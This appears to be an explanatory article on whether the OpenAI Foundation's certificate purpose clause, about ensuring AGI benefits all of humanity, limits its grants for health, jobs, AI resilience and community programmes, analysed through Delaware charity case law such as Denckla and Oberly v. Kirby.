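# Does OpenAI's charitable purpose limit what the OpenAI Foundation may fund?

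## What is the OpenAI Foundation, and what does it fund?

The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware nonprofit corporation that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company behind ChatGPT. The foundation's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

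The Foundation is the largest charity in the United States by assets, and it began giving money away on a large scale in 2026. Its programmes cover research on the safety of AI models, Alzheimer's laboratories, legal aid offices, local newsrooms and a jazz workshop in Nashville. Lawyers, campaigners and OpenAI disagree about whether its mission allows it to fund all of these, and whether it must fund safety work.

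### How a nonprofit came to control a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and most of the work moved there. The nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to tax filings reviewed for the Associated Press in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026). In 2024 it took in $4,433 in contributions and gave away $7.6 million. The OpenAI Foundation's tax return for that year, *2024 IRS990 OpenAI*, shows net assets of about $14 million. Despite its small budget, the nonprofit's board kept legal control of the subsidiary throughout this period.

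In 2024 OpenAI's management set out to restructure, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, pressed for a conversion to a for-profit company. The plan met strong opposition and lawsuits (Νιάκα, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation*). After nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025. *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), by board chair Bret Taylor, announced the terms. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the for-profit, which became OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a business whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation received about 26% of the company's equity, then worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. It also received a warrant,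 which gives it the right to more shares if the company's valuation reaches a set milestone.

The Foundation controls the company with a holding of only 26% because it has a special class of shares, Class N, which carries the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, counts those powers among the protections the attorneys general preserved. The two boards have nearly the same members. In June 2026, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also had a vote on the company's board, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The overlap has drawn complaints about conflicts of interest.

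The Foundation can therefore pursue its mission in two ways, by steering the company and by spending money. Taylor wrote that the business and the Foundation would both advance the mission. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University, told Beaty that people look at whether the wealth goes to a charitable objective, but that whether the product serves humanity is equally important. This makes it harder to judge the grants on their own. A director accused of spending too little on safety could answer that the Foundation promotes safety mainly through its control of OpenAI Group.

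### What the Foundation owns

The Foundation's latest tax filing, which became public in December 2026, covers its finances at the end of 2025. It then held interests in OpenAI worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). This included about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. Νιάκα notes that the 26% stake OpenAI announced in 2025 excludes those rights, so figures for the equity alone and for the whole holding can differ by tens of billions of dollars without any change in the company's value.

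The equity stake's value has almost certainly risen since, because OpenAI raised money at rising valuations during 2026. Not For Private Gain put it at close to $200 billion in September 2026.

Nearly all of this wealth is shares in one company, which do not yet trade on a public market. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 without setting a date. Until the Foundation can sell or borrow against its shares on a large scale, or the company gives it cash, it will be able to spend far less in a year than it owns. In 2025 it gave away about $41 million, or roughly 0.02% of its year-end holdings. Giving $1 billion a year would be about 0.6% of those holdings.

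### The programmes and the grants

Before the restructuring closed, OpenAI convened a temporary advisory commission on its nonprofit work. The commission urged much larger resources for the nonprofit and wide consultation with communities. The first result was the People-First AI Fund, which the nonprofit launched in September 2025 with $50 million. Nearly 3,000 organisations applied. In December 2025 the Foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 community groups across the United States, an average of a little under $200,000 each. These grants made up almost all of its giving for the year.

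It handed out the remaining $9.5 million in June 2026, mostly for health. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists the recipients, who include:

- Every Cure, which uses an AI system to score about 3,000 approved drugs against some 18,500 diseases in search of new uses for them;
- Dollar For, which helps low-income patients apply to have hospital bills forgiven;
- the Manton Center at Boston Children's Hospital, which is building an AI assistant for diagnosing rare genetic diseases;
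- the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, which will train local reporters to use AI tools.

A second fund of $50 million followed on 1 October 2026, for 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) sorts them into community services, arts and culture, and local journalism. Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance, in California, is trying out AI tools for taking on new clients and material in several languages. The Nashville Jazz Workshop plans a searchable archive of its concerts and an AI companion for new listeners. The August Wilson African American Cultural Center in Pittsburgh plans to use AI for office work so that staff have more time for artists.

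These grants are unrestricted, so each recipient decides how to spend the money and may use any AI tool or none. Any connection to AI comes from how the Foundation selected the group and what the group hopes to try, not from the terms of the grant.

The community funds are much smaller than the commitment the Foundation made as part of the restructuring. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and what OpenAI calls "AI resilience". Taylor compared AI resilience to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet, and described it as practical technical work to maximise AI's benefits and minimise its risks. He set no timetable and did not divide the $25 billion between the two areas.

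In March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programmes. Part of that billion counts towards the $25 billion. He also named the people who would run the work. Jacob Trefethen would lead life sciences, having overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, would lead AI resilience. Anna Makanju, a former vice president at OpenAI, would help other charities adopt AI. The Foundation had been searching for an executive director but had still not appointed one by September.

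**Life sciences.** The largest named grants so far are in medicine. In April 2026 the Foundation was completing more than $100 million in grants to six institutions for Alzheimer's research. Trefethen's *AI for Alzheimer's* justifies the choice by starting from the AGI mission and arguing that AI is well suited to such a complex disease. One partner, the Arc Institute, a research centre in California, alters human tissue models in many ways, measures the effects, and uses the results to improve AI models of the disease, which then inform the next experiments. Other partners design proteins with AI and test them in the laboratory, or look for signs of the disease in blood.

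AI is less central to the part of the plan that tests cheap treatments no longer under patent, though that part does use AI to study anonymised patient data. Trefethen's examples of these treatments are lithium orotate and an older shingles vaccine. Companies have little reason to pay for such trials. This is a familiar argument for charitable funding of medicine, and it would hold if AI did not exist.

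On 15 September 2026, the Foundation announced at least $125 million more for publicly available health data. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, argue that many remaining medical breakthroughs need new observations as well as better models, and that no single institution has enough incentive to pay for data everyone can use. One grantee, OpenADMET, will build open datasets and run competitions to test whether AI can predict how the body absorbs and distributes a drug. Another, CTD Commons, will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of abandoned drugs. The University of North Carolina will measure which targets appear on the surface of tumour cells, and how strongly the immune system reacts to them, to help design personal cancer vaccines.

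**Jobs and the economy.** In May 2026 the Foundation committed an initial $250 million to what it calls economic futures. Siddarth and Zaremba's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* divides the work into measuring how AI changes employment and wages, supporting workers and communities through disruption, and designing new ways to share the gains. The last part includes pilot studies of taxes on capital and of public wealth funds like Norway's. This work addresses AI's harms as well as its benefits, since the money is meant to ease disruption that OpenAI's own products may help cause.

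**AI resilience.** By June 2026 the Foundation was completing more than $130 million in grants under this heading. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, names four areas:

- defence against engineered pandemics;
- the security of critical computer systems;
- the safety of AI models themselves;
- the effects of AI on young people.

Model safety is the area closest to what AI researchers usually mean by AI safety. It covers independent testing, public ways to check that deployed models are safe, and research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving alignment. He still calls that work critical, but now sees it as one part of a larger task. He gives no separate funding figure for model safety.

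The Rockefeller Foundation has announced a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to help cities improve public services with AI.

By December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars of it, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026), a Chinese report on the tax filing. The figure isn't broken down by programme, but separate announcements allow a rough breakdown. For 2026 they add up to at least $225 million for life sciences, $250 million for jobs, at least $130 million for AI resilience and about $60 million for communities, or some $665 million excluding the Rockefeller partnership. These sums mix money already granted with money only promised, and they leave around $300 million of the billion unexplained, so the proportions could change considerably. On these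 numbers, AI resilience receives about a fifth of the $665 million, and an unknown part of that goes to model safety.

### The law in outline

Founders create a nonprofit corporation as they would a business company, by filing a document with a state, and a board of directors runs it. It has no shareholders. It may earn a surplus of any size, but it may not distribute that surplus as profit to its directors or anyone else.

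A charitable purpose is the public end that a charity's assets must serve. The law recognises many such ends, including education, science, health and the relief of poverty, and each charity states its own in its founding document. A gift can therefore be charitable in the general sense but fall outside a particular charity's purpose. For example, a charity for rescuing stray dogs has no obvious reason to fund cancer research. Nobody disputes that curing Alzheimer's disease is a charitable end, but there is a dispute over whether it falls within the OpenAI Foundation's purpose. The answer depends on how broadly one reads the phrase about AGI benefiting all of humanity.

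Charities have no owners who could sue the directors for misusing money, and the people they are meant to help are often too numerous and scattered to do so. State law therefore makes the attorney general, the state's chief law officer, responsible for protecting the public's interest in charitable assets, with power to demand information and go to court. The Foundation answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its offices. By Not For Private Gain's count, they obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI before they let its restructuring go ahead.

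With those terms in place, the dispute over the grants separates into three questions:

- What does the purpose permit? If it covers only the safe development of AGI, the directors may have no authority to support a jazz archive or a trial of a shingles vaccine. If it also covers spreading the benefits of AI, the drug-prediction datasets look safe and the vaccine trial less so.
- What does the purpose require? Every health grant could be lawful and the directors could still be failing in a duty to fund work on safety. Or they could be free to spend nothing on it.
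- Who can enforce the answer? A limit may bind the directors in law while nobody with the right to sue is willing to do so. An attorney general may also extract promises that go further than the purpose does.

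## What does OpenAI's founding document say its purpose is?

A Delaware nonprofit's founding document is its certificate of incorporation, which includes a clause defining the corporation's purpose. OpenAI has had two versions of this clause, one from December 2015 and one from April 2020. The 2020 clause contains the phrase about AGI and humanity that OpenAI quotes as its mission, followed by several lines that public accounts of the mission usually leave out.

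### The 2015 certificate

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit sent to California's charity registry, includes its first certificate of incorporation. Article Third of the certificate says the corporation exists "exclusively for charitable and/or educational purposes", as section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code uses those words. Nearly every American charity has a sentence like this because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) requires one before it grants tax exemption. The article also says that OpenAI's "specific purpose" was "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence".

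The rest of the article adds that the technology will benefit the public, that the corporation will seek to open-source it (publish it for anyone to use) "when applicable", and that the corporation is not organized for private gain. It ends with a catch-all that lets the corporation do anything lawful for a Delaware nonprofit "in furtherance of its purposes". The plural "purposes" gives some support to reading the general clause as a purpose in its own right.

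Article Third does not contain the words "safe", "humanity" or "artificial general intelligence". OpenAI did mention safety in the 2017 form, where it answered a question about its primary activity by saying it wanted to help the world build safe AI and to spread AI's benefits widely and evenly. In a letter to California's attorney general, the consumer group Public Citizen (2024) quoted another part of that answer as the nonprofit's "express purpose". But the answer described activities, and OpenAI had replaced the actual purpose clause almost four years earlier. The certificate also committed OpenAI only to "seek" to open-source technology where applicable. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* overstates that commitment when it describes OpenAI's original purpose as making its findings public and royalty-free.

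Article Fifth "irrevocably dedicated" the corporation's property to the purposes in Article Third. If the corporation dissolved, however, whatever remained after its debts could go to any tax-exempt body with charitable, educational or religious aims, or to a government for a public purpose. Its remaining assets could therefore have gone to a seminary, for example, even though OpenAI had no evident authority to give one a grant while it was operating.

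The broad wording on leftover assets is weak evidence that the founders did not much mind where the money ended up. The IRS requires a charity's leftover assets to stay in charitable or public use, and drafters tend to copy standard wording to satisfy that requirement. The contrast within Article Fifth also suggests that the founders did mind, since whoever drafted it had broad wording available and used it only for the case where the corporation no longer existed.

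### The 2020 amendment

OpenAI amended the certificate on 23 April 2020, according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the two attorneys general from former OpenAI employees, law professors and others. *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), by a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, quotes nearly all of the new clause. The petitioners took the text from a brief that Delaware's attorney general filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. After a general sentence about charitable purposes, the clause has these parts:

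- The specific purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".
- One means of doing so follows directly: "including by conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research".
- The corporation "may also" carry out research or otherwise support efforts "to safely develop and distribute such technology and its associated benefits".
- Those efforts can include studying how the technology affects society, and backing "related educational, economic, and safety policy research and initiatives".
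- The public is to gain from whatever technology results, and the corporation "will seek to distribute it" for that end where this applies.

The petitioners' quotation ends there with an ellipsis. The open letter's quotations show that the amended certificate still bars "the private gain of any person".

The amendment changed OpenAI's purpose from an activity in 2015, funding AI technology and its distribution, to an outcome since 2020, ensuring that AGI turns out well for everyone. It lets the corporation do research as well as fund it, and replaces "the public" with "all of humanity" in the main phrase. It also removes the promise to open-source technology, a change the petitioners call an illegal diversion of charitable assets. Whether the amendment could release money OpenAI received under the old clause from that clause's limits depends on the law about changing a charity's purpose.

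Safety first appeared in the certificate in 2020, but only in the sentence after the one that states the main purpose. There, "safely" and "safety" follow the words "may also", so the certificate explicitly permits safety work without explicitly requiring it. Anyone who thinks the Foundation must fund safety has to derive that duty from the main purpose, by arguing that unsafe AGI could not benefit all of humanity.

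The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". In the clause as the petitioners quote it, "including" introduces AI research, and safe development appears in the optional sentence. By combining the two, the press release makes safety part of the core purpose. A press release cannot amend a certificate, but Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, legally represents the Foundation's beneficiaries, so her office's understanding of the clause has practical weight.

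The same press release attributes this mission to the corporation registered in Delaware in 2015. OpenAI (2025) likewise told the court in the Musk case that it had had "one mission" since its founding. The 2015 purpose clause does not contain the mission's wording, though OpenAI's account may fairly describe what the founders hoped for.

The nonprofit's new name in October 2025 would have required another amendment, because a Delaware certificate includes the corporation's name. The purpose was supposed to stay the same, since under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) the nonprofit's mission "as currently codified in its Certificate of Incorporation" continues after the restructuring. In their *November Update*, the campaigners at Not for Private Gain recalled doubting that the nonprofit would keep its mission at all, because OpenAI had described its future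 work as charitable initiatives in health care, education and science. The 2020 clause doesn't mention health care or science in general, and it includes education only where it is "related" to the technology.

### How the bylaws tie grants to the certificate

The bylaws (internal rules) that OpenAI adopted in January 2016 and also sent to California let it make grants "for the purposes expressed in this corporation's Certificate". The board has ultimate control over every grant and may refuse any request in its "absolute discretion". It decides when a grantee must account for its spending. It may also withdraw its approval and use the money elsewhere, but only for something else within the certificate's purposes. The directors can therefore choose almost freely, but only among grants that fit those purposes.

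The bylaws do not restate the purpose. They point to the certificate, so the 2020 amendment automatically changed which grants qualify.

OpenAI has since changed at least part of these rules. The 2016 bylaws allow at most seven directors, but OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers, lists eight independent ones. The directors could easily make such a change, because only the corporation's members could amend the bylaws and the directors were the members. But the limit on grants does not depend on the old wording. In Delaware a certificate outranks bylaws, so no bylaw can authorise a grant that the certificate rules out.

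### The main phrase, word by word

Courts read a certificate much as they read a contract. The open letter sets out the rules and cites the cases. Delaware judges give clear words their plain meaning and look at outside evidence only if the words are ambiguous. California judges will consider outside evidence whenever it supports a meaning the words could reasonably have. There is plenty of outside evidence about OpenAI's purpose, including the Charter, testimony to Congress and years of tax filings. The clause is unclear enough in places that a Delaware judge might well consider this evidence.

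No charity can guarantee the effects of a technology that many companies and governments are building, so a court would have to treat "ensure" as an aim. It is still a stronger word than "promote" or "support", and a director who took it seriously would ask what could stop AGI from benefiting everyone and what the Foundation is well placed to do about it.

OpenAI's purpose is also limited to ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, which is narrower than benefiting humanity by any means. If the Foundation sold shares and bought mosquito nets, many people would benefit, but AGI would be involved only as the source of the money.

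Before the amendment, Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told a congressional committee that OpenAI's goal was to ensure that powerful AI benefits everyone. He said it pursued this goal through technical work and by analysing AI's impacts. The 2020 clause contains the same two methods, research and the study of societal effects, and adds support for related initiatives. This suggests that its drafters had in mind a laboratory with a policy team. They were probably not thinking of a grantmaker with more than a hundred billion dollars, which may be why the clause fits the Foundation's present work so loosely.

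The quoted clause doesn't define "artificial general intelligence", and OpenAI has used several definitions. The Charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines it as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". In the Musk case, OpenAI described it as AI that can outperform humans. A system could meet one of these definitions but not another. For example, it could be smarter than nearly everyone at solving problems on a screen and still not meet the Charter's definition, because a large share of paid work is physical.

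The purpose clause doesn't say how to determine whether AGI has arrived or who decides, so it doesn't settle whether today's AI counts. In October 2025 Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, wrote of the nonprofit's path to major resources "before AGI arrives", which placed AGI in the future. The models have improved considerably since then, but a lawyer would be unwise to defend a grant on the ground that current models are AGI.

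OpenAI's purpose may cover existing AI as well as AGI. A charity that exists to make a future technology go well has to act before the technology arrives. The purpose clause refers to "artificial intelligence research", without the word "general". OpenAI's Charter also says that AI will affect society broadly before AGI exists, and it treats those earlier effects as OpenAI's concern where they bear on its mission. OpenAI's lawyers went further in their 2025 letter, describing partnerships to train young people in technology and to keep asylum seekers informed about their cases as part of "making AGI available to all". Those projects used the ordinary AI products of the time, so the letter treats AI and AGI as nearly the same thing. The letter is useful evidence of how OpenAI understands its purpose, but it deserves less weight than the Charter because the lawyers wrote it to defend OpenAI,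 whereas OpenAI published the Charter before the dispute.

The phrase "benefits all of humanity" covers both safety and distribution, because AGI would not benefit all of humanity if it caused a catastrophe, or if it was safe but enriched only its owners. The founders had both in mind. The open letter, which is concerned mainly with safety and nonprofit control, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asking in 2018 who owns the technology, who gets it and where the dollars went. He answered that it belongs to everyone.

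"All of humanity" identifies the beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice uses the phrase that way when it explains whom the attorney general represents. The more workable reading is that the Foundation's work as a whole must serve people in general and may not favour investors, one country or OpenAI's customers. The phrase cannot mean that each grant must reach every person, because no grant could. A grant to a single neighbourhood could therefore qualify as part of a wider programme, though a programme confined to one country fits the phrase less well than research whose results anyone can use.

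### The tax-form mission statement

Much of the public argument about OpenAI's purpose concerns a different text. A tax-exempt organisation files a return called Form 990 each year, and one box asks it to describe its mission or most significant activities briefly. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared OpenAI's answers for the tax years 2016 to 2024. The main changes were these:

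- In 2016 the goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. OpenAI also wanted to help the world build safe AI, spread its benefits widely and share its plans openly.
- In 2018 the commitment to open sharing disappeared.
- In 2021 the mission became to build "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and OpenAI now intended to develop safe AI itself, where before it had wanted to help the world do so.
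- In 2022 OpenAI added a word, so that the AI it built would be AI that "safely benefits humanity".
- In 2024 it cut the whole statement to one sentence, that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

The *2023 Form 990* contains the last long version of OpenAI's mission statement. That version includes the word "safely", a goal of developing safe AI and distributing its benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible, and a statement that OpenAI is unconstrained by any need to make a financial return. The 2024 version dropped all of this language, but OpenAI's *2024 Form 990* still refers to the importance of AI that "safely benefits humanity" in its account of the year's work.

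Critics noticed that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from the mission statement on its tax return. The cut may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it did not change the legal purpose, because the certificate determines what the corporation may do. OpenAI can rewrite the mission statement each year without filing anything with Delaware. The statement still has some legal weight for tax exemption because, as Willison points out, the IRS can use it to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its mission. OpenAI adopted the certificate's current purpose clause in April 2020, while "safely" entered the mission statement in the return for 2022 and left it in the return for 2024. The certificate's main phrase never contained the word, so the 2024 cut, if anything, brought the tax form closer to that phrase. The next sentence of the certificate still contains "safely".

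The old statements could still help a court that found the clause ambiguous. The most useful is the one for 2020, the year of the amendment. It combined helping the world build safe AI with distributing AI's benefits as widely and evenly as possible, which suggests that OpenAI then saw the two as parts of one mission. The 2024 statement is weaker evidence because OpenAI was already planning to restructure that year and its purpose was in dispute.

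### Three readings of the clause

On the safety reading, the purpose covers only work to make the development and use of AGI safe and beneficial. Independent testing of AI models and research on alignment or how to govern AGI would qualify. Cancer research would not qualify, even if the researchers used AI.

The best textual argument for this reading starts from the main phrase, in which AGI itself must do the benefiting. The Foundation's job is therefore to influence AGI itself: how companies build it, who controls it and what it does. The only means mentioned in that sentence is AI research. The Charter supports this argument because it ties the mission's fulfilment to the kind of AGI that someone builds. OpenAI commits there to trying to build "safe and beneficial AGI" and will count its mission as fulfilled if its work helps others to do so. *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*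 (2023) describes directors' duties in similar terms, and the open letter quotes Altman's summary of the mission as "safe AGI that is broadly beneficial".

Not for Private Gain, a 2025 open letter, came close to the safety reading. Its signatories argued that a foundation for health care, education and science, however beneficial, would not advance OpenAI's specific purpose. They compared OpenAI's nonprofit to an imagined one, founded for safe nuclear technology, that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. The comparison fits the plan they opposed, in which the nonprofit would have given up control of the company. It fits less well now that the Foundation has kept control and also makes grants. The signatories acknowledged that the nonprofit was free to pursue ambitious charitable initiatives and had made grants before. They also asked for AGI's benefits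 to reach everyone, which concerns distribution as much as safety.

The main difficulty for the safety reading is the sentence saying that the corporation "may also" support efforts to distribute the technology's "associated benefits", as well as related educational and economic work. A defender could answer that these are minor additions to the main task, and that "safely" applies to distribution as well as development. Both points are fair, but the sentence still permits this work. People who hold the safety reading often add "safely" to the mission themselves. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* gives the mission as ensuring that AGI "is built safely and benefits all of humanity". The same article urges OpenAI to define in the company's own charter what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone, which would be unnecessary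 if the existing text already did so.

The open reading, at the other extreme, would allow any grant that benefits humanity, whether or not it relates to AI. One argument for it treats the general sentence about charitable purposes as a purpose of its own, which would permit anything charitable, and cites the plural "purposes" in the 2015 certificate as support. But the general sentence is there to satisfy the IRS, and if it authorised every charitable act, the drafters would have had no reason to state a specific purpose. Readers of contracts also normally let a specific term limit a general one.

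A better argument for the open reading is that the technology's "associated benefits" could include the wealth it creates. A year before the amendment, when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, it announced that most of the value it created, "monetary or otherwise", should benefit everyone, a statement the open letter quotes. If profits from AI are among AI's benefits, then the Foundation distributes those benefits whenever it gives money away, whether the recipient treats malaria or runs a theatre. This argument has some force, especially if AGI produces the enormous wealth that OpenAI's leaders have predicted. But it would leave the clause with almost no effect on grants, because the purpose would only prevent insiders and investors from receiving the money, without restricting what it could be used for.

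Even OpenAI's own temporary advisory body, the OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), did not go that far. It wrote broadly about dignity, creativity and shared flourishing, but described them as things that technology would make possible.

The AI-linked reading lies between the two. It covers both safety work and spreading the benefits of AI, so a health or community grant qualifies if AI plays a real part in it. It rests on the phrase "such technology and its associated benefits", which lists the benefits separately from the technology, so they must be more than access to the technology. A medicine that researchers found with AI is an obvious candidate. The permission to support related educational and economic initiatives is further evidence for this reading. OpenAI took roughly this position in its 2025 letter, where its lawyers wrote that the nonprofit's resources would support programmes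 to "scale the benefits of AI across many different communities".

One objection is that the phrase is in the optional sentence, but this makes little difference to what the Foundation may fund, because a certificate that permits an activity gives the directors authority for it. A more serious objection is that "such technology" refers to AGI, the technology in the previous sentence, and if AGI does not exist yet, it has no benefits to distribute. But the same words apply to safety, so if they meant AGI alone, the sentence would not authorise work on the safe development of today's models either, and supporters of the safety reading would lose much of what they want to fund. Reading "such technology" to include the AI systems that lead up to AGI avoids that result and fits the reference to AI research just before.

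The AI-linked reading therefore accounts for more of the clause than its rivals do. But "associated" and "related" don't specify how close the connection to AI must be. A grant to design new proteins with AI has a strong connection. A grant for a conventional trial of an old medicine has almost none, unless researchers used AI to choose the medicine or will use it to analyse the results. An unrestricted grant to a charity that might use a chatbot for office work falls somewhere in between.

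## How tightly does the law bind a charity to its stated purpose?

A charity may not spend its money outside the purposes in its founding document, even on something equally charitable. Within those purposes, the directors choose what to fund. A judge ruling on one of the OpenAI Foundation's grants would first decide whether it fell within the purpose. The judge would not defer to the directors on that point, because the meaning of a certificate of incorporation is a question of law. If the grant was within the purpose, the judge would rarely ask whether another grant would have done more good.

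American judges and regulators enforce charitable gifts on their terms even when they believe other terms would serve the public better, according to *An Introduction to the Law and Regulation of Non-Profit Organizations*, a legal guide. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, calls a nonprofit's purpose "a binding commitment made to the public". In *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, she and Horwitz wrote that the law lets a nonprofit abandon its purpose only in extraordinary circumstances, and that OpenAI's did not qualify.

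The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, sets out the general rules in its *Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* (2021). Courts often follow the institute's restatements, which summarise American law, but do not have to. A charity's purposes must benefit the public and appear in its organizational documents, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* explains. The Restatement treats the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case, as the primary source on what counts as a charity and how its purpose may change. A judge faced with a vague purpose would therefore look mainly to earlier decisions. The most useful ones concern two family foundations, a medical college and a hospital.

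### Trust law and corporate law

A charity can be a trust or a corporation, and the law forbids either one to fund a cause outside its stated purpose. In a charitable trust, a donor gives property to trustees, who must use it on the terms of the trust document. Trustees who fund a different cause commit a breach of trust. A charitable corporation owns its property, and directors who fund a cause outside the purposes in its certificate of incorporation act ultra vires, or beyond the corporation's powers.

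Charitable trusts and charitable corporations differ mainly in how closely courts supervise everything else. Trust law holds trustees to the donor's intentions and almost completely bars them from dealing with the charity for their own benefit. Corporate law gives directors more discretion. Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to informed decisions that directors make in good faith and without a conflict of interest.

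Delaware's highest court chose to apply corporate law to charitable corporations in a dispute over William H. Donner's fortune. Donner had first set up a charity for cancer research. In 1945 he moved its assets into a broader one, later renamed the Independence Foundation. After he died in 1953, its family members and outside members quarrelled about which grants to make. The directors eventually gave about $25 million, some 55% of the assets, to a new foundation that the family would control. One of Donner's adopted daughters argued on appeal that the directors were in the position of trustees, who may not hand their responsibilities to someone else.

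In *Denckla v. Independence Foundation* (1963), Justice Wolcott held that an outright gift to a charitable corporation does not create a trust in the technical sense. The corporation must use the money "solely for its corporate purposes", which its certificate and bylaws define. A true trust arises only if the donor attaches express conditions. The size of the grant at issue was a question of degree for the board to decide.

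Under this rule, a donor who attached written conditions to a past gift to OpenAI might have created a separate limit on that gift. But nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI Group, and the certificate would be the main limit on that wealth.

The Independence Foundation's purpose resembled OpenAI's in one respect, since its certificate directed the money to activities that promote "the well-being of mankind and the alleviation of human suffering". Wolcott read this as covering any charitable activity. The certificate also stated that its list of specific powers was not meant to limit the general purpose. But OpenAI's clause instead follows a general sentence about charity with a specific purpose concerning AGI.

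Other founders have written plainly open clauses. The James Irvine Foundation's founding document lists its purposes as "public welfare, health, education, comfort, happiness and general well-being", with a preference for Californians, as quoted in *Smith v. the James Irvine Foundation* (1967), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. The directors of such a charity could fund almost anything charitable. OpenAI's lawyers could have used similar wording but did not. *Denckla* shows that Delaware judges will read broad words broadly, but it gives little support to the open reading of a clause that names a particular technology.

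### Delaware: Oberly v. Kirby

The leading Delaware case on the duties of a charity's directors arose from a family dispute over control of the F.M. Kirby Foundation. Fred M. Kirby founded it in 1931 for religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational purposes. Its members elected the directors, and by 1973 the founder's grandson Fred was the only member left. In 1984 he secretly made his wife and four children members. His brother and two sisters, who were directors, responded in 1986 with a bylaw that would have made the directors the only members. Fred and his family then voted the three of them off the board.

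The siblings sued, and Delaware's attorney general joined them. The attorney general also challenged a 1985 deal. About 80% of the foundation's assets were then shares in Alleghany, a company that Fred chaired. The foundation swapped those shares at market prices for American Express stock that Alleghany owned. All four of the foundation's directors held large blocks of Alleghany stock, so they had a personal interest in Alleghany's side of the deal.

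Nobody in the case complained that the foundation had funded the wrong causes, and its purposes were so broad that such a complaint would have been hard to make. The court applied its principles about charitable goals to a dispute over control and a sale of shares, so extending them to grants requires an inference, though a fairly safe one.

In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the attorney general asked the court to apply trust law, arguing that charitable trusts and charitable corporations serve the same ends. Justice Walsh refused, reasoning that a founder chooses a legal form knowing that different rules come with it, and that Kirby's choice of a corporation deserved respect. He added that courts could not second-guess the wisdom of a charity's "facially valid" decisions any more than they could those of a business.

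Walsh added, however, that because a charity has a limited purpose, its directors and members owe it "a special duty to advance its charitable goals" and must also safeguard its assets. An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals, or that jeopardises the charity's assets, violates the certificate and is ultra vires.

Fred won on almost every point. The court found that he had violated the certificate by leaving the foundation with too few members for eleven years, but he had since filled the vacant places. He treated his siblings unkindly, but this did not harm the charity. The share swap was fair because the foundation had to sell, and it got a better price than it could have got elsewhere.

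*Oberly* gives the OpenAI Foundation's directors wide freedom within its purpose. If research on Alzheimer's disease and work on AI's effects on children both fit that purpose, a Delaware judge is unlikely to rule that the board chose the wrong one or should have split the money differently.

The board has no such freedom to decide what the purpose means. Walsh treated the certificate as a kind of contract, which the court would interpret for itself. He struck down the siblings' bylaw because the certificate specifically let the existing members elect new ones, and the directors' general power to regulate membership could not override that provision. A judge who read OpenAI's clause the same way would give the specific purpose about AGI priority over the general sentence about charity. Walsh also refused to give legal weight to a 1966 letter in which the founder's son hoped that later generations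 would help manage the foundation. The letter might have helped if the certificate had been ambiguous. A Delaware court would probably treat OpenAI's Charter and public statements the same way.

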